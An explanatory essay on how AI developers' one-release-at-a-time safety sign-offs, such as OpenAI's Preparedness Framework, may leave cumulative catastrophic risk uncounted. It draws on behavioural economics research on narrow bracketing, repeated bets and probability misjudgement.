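# Narrow bracketing in AI release decisions: whether judging each model alone leaves cumulative catastrophic risk uncounted

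## What is narrow bracketing, and what does a release sign-off decide?

Narrow bracketing is a term from behavioural economics for deciding each of several risky choices on its own, without considering how they combine. Suppose an AI developer's rule is that a release may carry up to a 1% risk of catastrophe. The company develops twenty models in turn, and its staff estimate a 1% risk for each, so every release is approved. After twenty releases, the company has accepted roughly an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe if the risks are independent, and nobody had the job of asking whether that was acceptable.

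The figures are fictional, and real developers mostly avoid putting a number on the risk. But the procedure resembles the real one, in which developers mostly approve models one release at a time, against a limit for that release.

### Where the terms come from

Broad bracketing, the opposite of narrow bracketing, means making a set of choices together, based on their combined outcome. For example, an investor brackets narrowly when picking a retirement fund based only on that fund's possible returns, and broadly when considering how the fund would affect the whole portfolio.

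The idea predates the term "narrow bracketing". In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to make two gambling decisions together, and most chose a combination that was plainly worse than another available one. They proposed that people usually evaluate an act in a "minimal account", which includes only its direct consequences. Someone considering a gamble counts the money at stake in it but leaves out other assets and the results of earlier gambles. This takes less effort and fits the intuition that consequences belong to the acts that cause them. Both reasons carry over easily to a company reviewing an AI model, because reviewing one model is already a large job and it seems natural to count against each release only the harm it would cause.

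Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification bias*, later used the term "choice bracketing" for people's tendency to treat choices differently when they face them together than when they face them separately. Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999), in *Choice Bracketing*, extended the term to a wide range of such findings and gave "broad" and "narrow" their present sense. They argued that broad bracketing generally leads to better results because it lets people take all the consequences of their actions into account, but that narrower bracketing produces better decisions in some situations.

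Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, define the distinction mathematically. Suppose a person chooses one option from each of n menus, x₁ from the first, x₂ from the second and so on, and cares only about the total. Let u measure how good a total is. A broad bracketer chooses the options that maximise u(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ). A narrow bracketer maximises u(x₁), then u(x₂) and so on, ignoring the other choices each time. Someone in between maximises a weighted average of the two, which is α times the value of the present choice alone plus (1 − α) times the value of the total. Bracketing is purely narrow when α is 1 and purely broad when α is 0.

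The utility function u is the same in every version. A narrow bracketer has ordinary preferences and sees each option correctly, but is wrong about which options are available. So a developer could estimate each model's risk perfectly and still end up with a total risk that it would have refused.

### A release sign-off, step by step

A release sign-off is a developer's formal decision that a particular model may go into use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such procedure in detail. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is preparing another version, but in May OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

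The sign-off process begins with tests of what the model can do. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and speeding up AI research itself. It runs automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release, and staff decide in advance which scores would count as a warning. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available tooling, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. Where the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or sessions in which outside experts try to put the model to harmful use. The automated results go into a Capabilities Report.

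A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then compares the findings with the company's two thresholds for each kind of capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. If the model reaches neither threshold, the group may recommend no further action, and the remaining steps don't apply. If it reaches either one, OpenAI must apply stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how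 to exploit them without human direction.

For a model over a threshold, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report. They list how severe harm could occur "for the given deployment", match each possibility to the safeguards against it, record how well those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. Safeguards against malicious users may include refusals that withstand attempts to trick the model, monitoring that catches abuse early, and limiting access to people the company trusts. Safeguards against a model that might cause harm on its own include oversight of its actions and limits on what it can access. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those from earlier releases.

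The Safety Advisory Group then judges the remaining risk, and must be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not specify how low the probability of such harm must be. The group considers the model's abilities, the ways harm could occur, the evidence on safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models.

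It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The question is whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts it. The process does not include adding this model's remaining risk to that of earlier models.

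### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's High or Critical, is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size. In American aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

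Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because society cares about harm and capability is only a stand-in for it. The harm a capable model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well prepared everyone else is. Risk thresholds also let a company hold cyberattacks and biological attacks to the same expected number of deaths. If it uses capability thresholds, it may accept quite different levels of risk for the two without noticing.

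Yet they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and to use risk thresholds to help set them, because nobody can estimate the risk well. Past incidents provide little data, so estimates rest on modelling and expert opinion, which are least reliable for rare, enormous events. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable. And a hard numerical limit gives a company a reason to produce a low number, which is easy to do when the range of defensible estimates is so wide.

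Developers have mostly taken the same approach. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes capability thresholds as the most commonly used type and a workable compromise, because developers can measure capability more easily than risk. Risk was still hard to measure in September 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it treated the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as a goal.

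This is all reasonable, but ratings of "below High" for several models can't be combined into a total risk the way probabilities can. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model necessarily accepts some level of risk, and give the example of a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon with instructions from the system. The company accepts that increase whether or not anyone has estimated it, so a long run of approvals under capability thresholds can build up a total risk that nobody could work out from the release documents.

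Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe across a series of releases. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses after safeguards, without subtracting what other models already make possible. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what available models already pose.

For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold should usually refer to the increase in risk that AI causes. They want companies to state this increase as an absolute amount, not a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They find it unclear whether to measure the increase from the world without current AI systems, the world with competitors' systems, or the world with the company's own earlier systems as well. The last baseline is troubling because each release is then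 judged only by the risk it adds to that of earlier models, so the total can grow a lot without any single increase looking large.

### The question

Deciding on releases one at a time is not in itself a mistake. A developer can hardly sign off on a model that does not exist yet. A company that expected twenty releases and wanted to keep the total risk under 5% could judge each model alone against a limit of 0.25%, which would hold the total to about 5%.

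The complaint is that a company may set a per-release threshold, a limit that each release must meet regardless of the others, without considering how many releases there will be. A 1% limit allows much more cumulative risk over the same period if a company releases a new model every month than if it releases one every two years. Koessler and colleagues argue similarly that a risk threshold should be stricter the shorter the period it covers, because a shorter period holds a smaller share of the overall risk. They suggest that twelve months might suit AI. It is a small step from their argument to say that a per-release limit should be stricter when releases are more frequent. The issue is somewhat urgent because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever.

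The question is whether such thresholds allow a total risk of catastrophe that developers would reject if they saw it as a single figure.

Applying research on bracketing to release decisions requires an inference. Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires to students in a classroom. Ellis and Freeman had their subjects divide up investments, share money between other people and shop for fictitious goods. A release committee works from written reports with a great deal of money at stake, and it might do better or worse than a student. A company's procedure can also require somebody to add up the risks or leave that task unassigned.

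There is also a more fundamental doubt about whether judging releases one at a time misses anything. Releases are separable if deciding each alone gives the same answer as deciding them all together. Suppose each release brings benefits worth a 1% risk, and neither the benefits nor the risks depend on the company's other models. Then twenty such releases may well be worth their combined 18% risk, and judging them one at a time loses nothing. People dispute whether real releases are separable. A new model may replace an old one instead of adding to it, and a safeguard reused across ten models may have the same flaw in all of them.

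## How do people who judge each risk alone choose, compared with people who add risks up?

The standard demonstration of narrow bracketing is the pair of gambling decisions that Tversky and Kahneman gave to 150 students, with instructions to look at both before answering either. The first decision was between:

- A: a sure gain of $240
- B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing

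The second was between:

- C: a sure loss of $750
- D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing

Most students chose A (84%), most chose D (87%), and 73% chose both.

### Why the popular pair is a mistake

A and D together combine a sure gain of $240 with a 75% chance of losing $1,000, which gives a 25% chance of ending up $240 ahead and a 75% chance of ending up $760 behind. B and C combine a sure loss of $750 with a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, which gives a 25% chance of ending up $250 ahead and a 75% chance of ending up $750 behind. B and C therefore has the same odds and pays $10 more either way, but only 3% of the students chose it. Economists call A and D "dominated" because nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose it, whatever their attitude to risk.

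The $10 loss comes from the first decision. B is worth $250 on average, so anyone who chooses A gives up $10 on average to avoid a gamble. Avoiding the gamble may be worth that much. But the students who then chose D took on a gamble just as large, although they could have avoided it by choosing C, at no cost on average.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this with their theory that people tend to play safe when they stand to gain and gamble when they stand to lose. Each habit is defensible by itself, but the two can combine to produce a worse total. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 86 other students to choose directly between the two totals, all of them chose the better one.

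In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the experiment in a London laboratory, mostly with students, and in a survey of the American public. They cut the stakes for the real-money version, so the first decision was between a sure £2.40 and a 25% chance of £10, and the second was between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. Some participants saw the two decisions separately, while others chose from a list of the four possible totals.

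| Experiment | Stakes | Chose the worse pair, decisions shown separately | Chose the worse pair, totals shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Imaginary, up to $1,000 | 73% | 0% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | Real for one student in ten, up to $20 | 60% | Not tried |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory | Real, up to £10 | 28% | 0% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory | Imaginary, up to £10 | 34% | Not tried |
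| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory | Imaginary, up to £1,000 | 54% | Not tried |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, survey | Imaginary, up to $1,000 | 66% | 6% |

Showing people the totals nearly eliminated the mistake. Paying them real money made no significant difference, and larger hypothetical stakes made the mistake more common. Education made no significant difference in the survey either.

Showing people the totals did not always work so well. In another of the survey's problems, the better pair matched the worse one half the time and beat it by $100 the other half. Half of the respondents chose the worse pair when they saw the decisions separately, and 29% still chose it when they saw the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for this. Narrow bracketing can't explain the 29%, since they had seen the totals, so some of the mistakes people make with separate decisions may have other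 causes too.

### A mistake almost anyone can make

The trick doesn't depend on people gambling on losses and playing safe on gains. It can also work on an investor who always dislikes risk, but dislikes it a little less when she has more money coming in. She values a coin toss for $0 or $100 at $40, so she would give up $10 of its $50 average to avoid the uncertainty. If the toss is for $1,000 or $1,100 instead, she values it at $1,047 and would give up only $3.

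She now faces two decisions at once. The first is between $41 for certain and a toss for $0 or $100. The second is between $1,046 for certain and a separate toss for $1,000 or $1,100. If she decides each alone, she takes the $41, because the first toss is worth only $40 to her, and she takes the second toss, because it is worth more to her than $1,046. She ends up with either $1,041 or $1,141. The opposite choices would have given her either $1,046 or $1,146, with the same odds.

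Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that a pair of decisions like this exists for nearly everyone who brackets narrowly. A person's risk premium for a gamble is how much of its average value they would give up to avoid the risk. Suppose adding a fixed sum to every outcome of some gamble changes this premium by more than, say, $5. Then someone can construct two unrelated decisions, each with two options, in which that person will choose a combination whose payoffs are all $5 lower than those of another combination they could have chosen. The investor's premium fell by $7, which is enough to allow a $5 loss.

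The exception is someone whose risk premium for a gamble stays the same however much money they have or expect to have. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and it includes people who care only about averages. The other gambles such a person faces don't affect whether they should take this one, so they lose nothing by judging each alone. Economists mostly agree that constant absolute risk aversion is not the best description of people's preferences. A similar condition matters for whether AI releases can be judged separately.

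Rabin and Weizsäcker showed that even someone who gives almost all of their attention to the total, and only a little to each decision by itself, can still choose badly when given a suitable pair of decisions, unless they meet the same condition.

The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but not that people face them often. Rabin and Weizsäcker did not try to estimate how much money people lose this way in ordinary life, but they pointed out that when a person makes many varied decisions, one bad pair is enough to make the whole set dominated.

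### How many people bracket narrowly?

The share of people who choose the dominated pair is a poor measure of how many bracket narrowly. In the real-money experiment, 40% of participants chose B and D, a pair that someone who enjoys gambling would choose whether they bracket broadly or narrowly. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated from their survey that about 89% of people bracket narrowly, but they had to assume that everyone has the same taste for risk.

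Ellis and Freeman designed their experiments to avoid this assumption. About 100 students did each of the three tasks: investing, sharing money and shopping. Each student made five decisions. Some decisions were split across two sheets, and the choices on both counted towards a single payoff. In the investing and sharing tasks, the same sheet could appear in another decision, alone or with a different second sheet. A narrow bracketer should fill in the repeated sheet the same way each time, because they ignore the other sheet, while a broad bracketer should change their answer to suit the total.

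In one of the investment decisions, the first sheet gave students ten tokens to divide between two assets. One paid $1 per token if a die came up 1 to 3, and the other paid $1.20 per token if it came up 4 to 6. The second sheet gave them sixteen tokens and two similar assets that both paid $1 per token. A cautious student who considered the sheets together would put all ten of the first tokens on 4 to 6, then balance the total by putting fourteen of the second tokens on 1 to 3 and two on 4 to 6. That student would get $14 whatever the die showed. The most common answer was to balance each sheet separately, which paid either $12 or $15.20, a riskier result that averages 40 cents less. Only one of the 99 students came close to the safe $14.

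Ellis and Freeman then worked out which rule best described each student, correcting for the fact that a vague rule fits more behaviour by chance.

| Task | Narrow | Broad | In between | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | 78% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Dividing money | 75% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Shopping | 67% | 27% | 5% | 1% |

These are classifications by best fit, and the fit is often loose. Only 40–43% of students followed narrow bracketing to within a couple of small slips, but just 0–15% followed broad bracketing that closely. Few people fell in between, so it seems that most people add risks up either fully or not at all.

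In the shopping task, the researchers set the value of every basket, so they could calculate how much people lost by bracketing narrowly. Narrow bracketers lost an average of $1.41 on one two-part decision and $1.67 on the other, while broad bracketers lost 29 cents and 11 cents. Both groups lost 3 or 4 cents on a decision with only one part, so the narrow bracketers did worse only when they had to combine two parts.

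Shopping also had the most broad bracketers, possibly because the task had a right answer, which students could look up in a table of payoffs, whereas the investing and sharing tasks depended partly on taste. Ellis and Freeman couldn't separate this explanation from others. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported weak evidence that students came closer to broad bracketing on their second two-part shopping decision than on their first, and no such improvement in the other tasks. If the table of payoffs helped, this is discouraging for release decisions, which have no such table.

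### Looking at both decisions is not enough

Some people bracket narrowly because they never look at the other decision, but that can't be the whole explanation. Ellis and Freeman reran the investment task online with 200 people and told some of them, in the instructions and on the decision screens, to examine both parts before choosing. They also showed some people the two parts side by side. Neither change had a significant effect, and only two of the 200 bracketed broadly.

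In the version with separate tabs, the researchers could see who had opened both parts before making their final choices. Of the 28 people who did so on both two-part decisions, 21 were still narrow bracketers. The share was slightly higher among those who hadn't looked, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some shoppers used an on-screen calculator to work out the value of a combined basket, and most of them still chose narrowly.

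Most people who had all the information and a reminder to use it didn't add the risks up, while most people who saw Rabin and Weizsäcker's list of totals chose well. The experiments suggest that giving an AI developer's committee the safety reports on the last ten models along with the report on the new one would do little to make it add up the risks. The equivalent of the list of totals would be an estimate of the combined risk from all eleven models. Ellis and Freeman suspect that stronger prompts and decision aids might work better than theirs did. Tversky and Kahneman expected that real problems, such as choosing a portfolio of investments, would be too complicated for people to combine without computational aids.

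Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk*, distinguishes narrow bracketing from correlation neglect, which means combining all the risks but wrongly treating them as unrelated. An AI developer could avoid narrow bracketing by adding up the risk from all its models, but still neglect correlation by forgetting that the models share a safeguard.

### Repeated bets

People rarely make real decisions in pairs on the same day. A release committee faces a series of similar risks, so experiments on repeated bets are a closer comparison than experiments on paired choices.

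In the best-known example, Samuelson (1963) recalled in *Risk and Uncertainty* that he offered some colleagues at lunch a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such tosses. Over 100 tosses he could expect to win $5,000, and he had less than one chance in a thousand of losing money overall.

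One explanation is that the colleague counted losses more heavily than gains. Suppose a dollar lost feels 2.5 times as important as a dollar gained. One toss then scores:

½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25

The score is negative, so he refuses. Two tosses judged together have a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200:

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = +25

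Now he accepts. His feelings about losses haven't changed, but a win can cancel a loss before he counts it. If he judged the same two tosses one at a time, he would score each at −25 and refuse both. (The real colleague told Samuelson that he would turn down two tosses as well. On this way of scoring, he must have counted losses at least three times as heavily as gains.)

Samuelson thought that accepting the 100 tosses was the mistake. If the colleague would refuse a single toss however much he had already won or lost, then after 99 tosses he should refuse the last one. So a series of 100 is no better than 99, which is no better than 98, and so on back to none. The argument works only if he would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could bring him to, and Samuelson noted that a long series might be acceptable if he would take single tosses once he was richer. Someone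 who thinks about their total wealth would have to be extremely cautious to refuse such a small, favourable bet at all those levels, but Ellis and Freeman point out that a narrow bracketer need only be slightly cautious.

This story is imperfect evidence because one toss and 100 tosses are different gambles, and someone can reasonably want one and not the other. Moher and Koehler, in *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance*, therefore separate it from a stricter test, in which people face the same series of bets and the only difference is whether they consider the bets one at a time or together.

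In *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, Redelmeier and Tversky (1992) found that participants, like Samuelson's colleague, sometimes rejected a single gamble but accepted repeated plays of it. Yet when one gamble stood out from a larger set, people tended to judge it as if the others weren't there. A release committee is in a similar position, because it has one model in front of it but knows there have been others and will be more.

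In a well-known version of the stricter test, Gneezy and Potters (1997) had participants play nine rounds of a lottery, in each of which they could bet part of a fixed sum. A bet had a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times its value and a two-thirds chance of being lost, so each dollar bet earned about 17 cents on average. One group chose a bet and saw the result every round, while the other fixed its bets for three rounds at a time. The group that chose every round bet less.

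Someone who looks at a single round sees a loss two times out of three. Someone who makes the same bet in three rounds and looks only at the total sees a loss just 30% of the time, because one win more than covers two losses. If people dislike losses more than they like gains, they will find the same lottery much more attractive when they look only at the total.

How well this result holds outside the laboratory is less certain. Beshears and colleagues (2017) used longer delays and more realistic investments, and their results suggest that the effect may be uncommon in those conditions. Other researchers have since found it again with realistic returns and longer horizons. The effect also appears in markets. In *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment*, Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters (2003) let participants trade a risky asset with one another, so anyone who took the longer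 view could profit from those who didn't. Prices were still significantly higher when people got less frequent feedback and had less freedom to change their decisions.

### Managers, traders and committees

Narrow bracketing also affects professionals. Redelmeier and Tversky found that physicians made different choices when they considered problems one at a time than when they considered them as a group. In *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle*, Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016) ran a field experiment with professional traders during their normal work. Traders who received price information less often invested about a third more in risky assets than those who received it frequently.

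The evidence on companies is thinner. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argued that managers tend to treat each problem as unique. This makes them too cautious, because they don't consider how a project's relative risk would shrink if it were grouped with others. It also makes them too optimistic, because they base their forecasts on the details of the current plan and ignore how similar plans turned out. Because these errors have opposite effects, it isn't obvious whether a company that judges projects singly will take too many risks or too few. The second error is a particular worry for AI developers, since a detailed report on one model's safeguards could lead readers to forecast from those details and ignore how similar safeguards performed.

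In *Misbehaving* (2015), the economist Richard Thaler describes asking 23 executives from one company whether each would accept a project for their own division with a 50% chance of making $2 million and a 50% chance of losing $1 million. Only three said yes. When Thaler asked the chief executive how many of the projects he would like the company to take on, he wanted all of them. Together, 23 independent projects would make $11.5 million on average, with less than a 5% chance of an overall loss.

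This is an anecdote, and the managers may not have been making a mistake. One explained that a success would earn him a pat on the back and perhaps a bonus, while a failure might get him fired. He may have understood the company's position and still refused because he would bear the loss alone. In that case, the company's incentives caused the narrow bracketing by giving only the chief executive a reason to care about the total, and teaching the managers about probability would not have helped.

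It is unclear how far these findings apply to a committee that approves AI models. In one respect, the committee is better placed than Thaler's managers, because the same people may review every release and could keep track of the total risk. They also have staff, a written procedure and weeks to think, while the students had only a few minutes.

In other respects, the committee's task is harder. The students knew every probability and only had to add two numbers, but a release committee often has no probabilities to add. The students also had both decisions in front of them, whereas releases come months apart. Ellis and Freeman did not test decisions spread over time, but they note that these allow more kinds of mistakes. People may ignore past results, future decisions, or both. For example, a committee that counted the risk from its earlier models could still use up all the risk it was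 willing to accept before the next model arrived.

People might be more likely to add risks up when the stakes are very large, but there is no experimental reason to count on it. Rabin and Weizsäcker thought that narrow bracketing becomes less plausible as the sums grow very large, yet their participants did worse with hypothetical sums in the thousands than in the tens. No laboratory can test what people do when a mistake could kill thousands. A committee seems likely to judge each release alone unless its procedure makes it do otherwise. This is a guess based on experiments with students, traders and doctors, none of which observed a committee making safety decisions.

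It is harder to apply these findings to the direction of the error in AI releases. Samuelson's colleague, the participants who bet round by round and Thaler's managers all turned down risks worth taking, whereas the worry about AI releases is that developers will accept too many. Adding up the bets made them look better because the wins would outweigh the losses. When each risk is a small chance of catastrophe, adding them up can make them look worse, as it does in studies of small risks that accumulate. Samuelson made the related point that an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the most it could lose.

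## When does judging risks one at a time lead to too much risk instead of too little?

Samuelson's coin toss and the other repeated bets were all favourable on average, so the main mistake people could make by judging them one at a time was to bet too little. When bets are unfavourable, judging each one alone can lead people to bet too much.

Webb and Shu (2017), in *Is broad bracketing always better?*, offered people both kinds. In one experiment, 291 people recruited online chose between playing a small gamble many times and accepting a fixed gain or loss. In one gamble, people could only lose money. They could play it 35 times, losing either 15 or 25 cents each time with equal probability, or lose $4 for certain. Some people read a description of the gamble and the number of plays. Others also saw a block of coloured dots for every play. The rest saw a chart of the possible totals and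 their probabilities. The percentages below are averages across each gamble and a version with ten times the money.

| Type of gamble | Chose it after reading the description | Chose it after seeing the dots as well | Chose it after seeing the chart of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains money on average | 63.0% | 53.0% | 77.5% |
| Loses money on average | 41.7% | 44.9% | 12.0% |
| Can only lose money | 36.5% | 41.4% | 9.5% |

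Even the luckiest possible player of the gamble that could only lose would lose 15 cents 35 times, or $5.25, which is worse than losing $4. More than a third of the people who read the description chose such gambles anyway. Using dots to remind people how many plays there were made no significant difference. Seeing the totals made people more willing to take good gambles and less willing to take bad ones.

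An AI release, though, brings benefits as well as some chance of catastrophe, and the committee is trying to judge whether the benefits justify the risk. If it weighs every release correctly and no release affects the risks or benefits of another, judging them together would lead to the same decisions. Narrow bracketing lets too much risk through only if it makes people underestimate the risk more than the benefit.

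### Costs too small to notice

Read, Loewenstein and Rabin described one way this can happen, which they called an adding-up effect. In the usual example, one cigarette gives noticeable pleasure but does too little harm to notice, so someone who decides about one cigarette at a time may smoke every one. At 20 a day, that comes to 7,300 a year, and the harm from that many is much harder to overlook.

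Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, offered a similar explanation of why few American motorists wore seat belts at the time, although most knew that belts worked. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. At those odds, buckling up hardly seems worth the trouble. But the average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. If accidents are independent, the probability of at least one fatal accident in that time is

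1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000

which is about 1%. The same calculation for disabling injuries gives 33%.

In a test of both sets of figures on 79 people, mostly students, 10% of those who read the single-trip odds thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of those who read the lifetime odds expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was also higher among those who read the lifetime odds (78%, compared with 54%).

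It is unclear how much of this difference came from the odds, because the two groups also read different advice. People who saw the single-trip figures read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", while those who saw the lifetime figures read that it was important and likely to be worth the effort. Slovic and colleagues also measured only intentions, and they warned that these might not last once people went back to making one safe trip after another.

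The comparison was also one-sided. The researchers added up the risk of 40,000 trips but not the effort of fastening a belt 40,000 times, which comes to about 55 hours at five seconds each. Seat belts are still well worth wearing. But adding up both risk and effort multiplies each by roughly the same number, so it should change someone's mind only if they had been counting the effort of each trip while treating its risk as zero.

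Someone who added up the risks of twenty AI models but not their benefits would be too cautious. The opposite error seems easier for a company to make, because it will notice the revenue and new customers from every release but may not notice a small chance of catastrophe.

### Cut-offs

People may also treat a risk as zero when its probability falls below some cut-off. Slovic and colleagues argued that people have to ignore most hazards to get on with their lives, and that the obvious ones to ignore are those with near-zero probabilities, such as falling elevators and bursting dams.

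Their evidence came partly from a farm management game in which players could insure against five natural hazards. The rarer hazards did more damage, so each had the same expected loss of $495, and insuring against any one of them cost $500. Only 33% of players insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have cost them the farm, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. Traditional economic theories of insurance predict the reverse, since people should most want protection from losses they couldn't bear.

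This evidence for a cut-off is ambiguous, because a third of the players did insure against the rarest hazard, and Slovic and colleagues thought that people might also see insurance as an investment and want a good chance of getting something back. But they had also found in the laboratory that having people consider a longer period could get them to insure against rare threats. A cut-off would explain this, because a longer period can raise the probability above it.

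An organisation can write a cut-off into its procedure. OpenAI's committee, for example, may recommend no further action for a model that falls below the High threshold. If a company counts the risk from every such model as zero, its estimate of the total risk will also be zero, however many it releases.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

A committee could try to add the risks up and still get the total wrong. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a combination of events. In a version that Tversky and Kahneman later made well known, people could bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, putting the marble back each time. They tended to prefer the single draw, although it has a 50%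 chance of success and the seven tries have a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷).

People seem to start from the probability of one event and adjust too little. So they guess too low for the chance that at least one of several events happens, and too high for the chance that they all happen. Both errors would make a series of AI releases look safer than it is, because the committee would underestimate the chance that at least one of twenty models causes a catastrophe and overestimate the chance that all twenty turn out fine.

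Later studies suggest that the errors are less uniform than this. *Narrative visualizations* (2025) notes that people underestimate accumulating risks on average, but the average may combine many who badly underestimate them with others who slightly overestimate them. The correct total can also seem so implausible that people stop trusting the data. In *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* (2023), website visitors guessed the risk of exposure at events of different sizes. Their guesses were only 2.5 points too low on average, largely because big errors in both directions cancelled out. A committee has only a handful of members, so their errors may not cancel, and it could badly underestimate or overestimate the risk.

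Calculating cumulative risk for people seems to help. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* (2020) argued that people probably can't estimate it accurately on their own. In a simulated task of navigating through storms, novices made better decisions when given calculated estimates.

Detailed safety reports could make a catastrophe seem less likely. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) investigated a bias that Karmarkar and Kupor had found in 13 experiments. People judge a risk to be less likely if they also learn the probability of each way it could happen. For example, people who read that a flea bite has a 58% chance of causing an infection will think infection less likely if they also read that 10% of people get it from one kind of flea, 8% from another, and so on. A safety report that listed ten routes to catastrophe, with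 a small probability for each, might reassure its readers in the same way.

This would be a separate problem from narrow bracketing, because the readers would look at the whole risk but misjudge its size. The company would still take too much risk.

### Why people might exaggerate small risks instead

People often exaggerate small risks, although the argument so far has been that they neglect them. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risks, people give small stated probabilities more weight than they deserve. This helps explain why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance.

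Overweighting small probabilities could make narrow bracketing too cautious even about catastrophes. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates imply that people treat a 1% chance of a loss roughly as if it were 4%, and an 18% chance as if it were 24%. Suppose a committee thinks this way about twenty releases that each carry a 1% risk, or about 18% together, and that the benefits are certain. If it judges each release alone, it will want benefits worth at least 4% of the harm a catastrophe would do. If it judges all twenty together, it will want benefits worth 24% of that harm in total, or 1.2% per release, which is less than a third as much.

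Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, also found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate the common ones. This doesn't quite contradict the farm game, because people can think a hazard more common than it is and still not insure against it. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people might ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight, so their theory makes no firm prediction about how people will treat a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

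People also weigh rare risks differently depending on how they learn about them. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev had some people read the odds of a gamble and others learn about it by drawing outcomes on a computer. The first group chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were. The second group chose as if they were less likely, partly because a small sample often misses a rare event. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster has a 48% chance of never seeing one.

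Slovic and colleagues made a similar point about driving. Every safe trip rewards people who didn't wear a seat belt and punishes those who did. A developer with twenty uneventful releases could be falsely reassured in the same way, because that record is weak evidence about small risks. Even if each release had carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the developer would have had a 12% chance of getting through all twenty without one.

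A release committee learns in both ways, since it reads a report on the new model and remembers how the earlier ones turned out. But the reports seldom give a probability of catastrophe that the committee could overweight, so it is more like the people who learned from draws.

### Rules that allow each act but not the series

Having a threshold at all creates a further problem, which would remain even if everybody judged probabilities perfectly. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised it about moral theories that absolutely forbid killing an innocent person. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and may or may not be doing so deliberately. The only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier.

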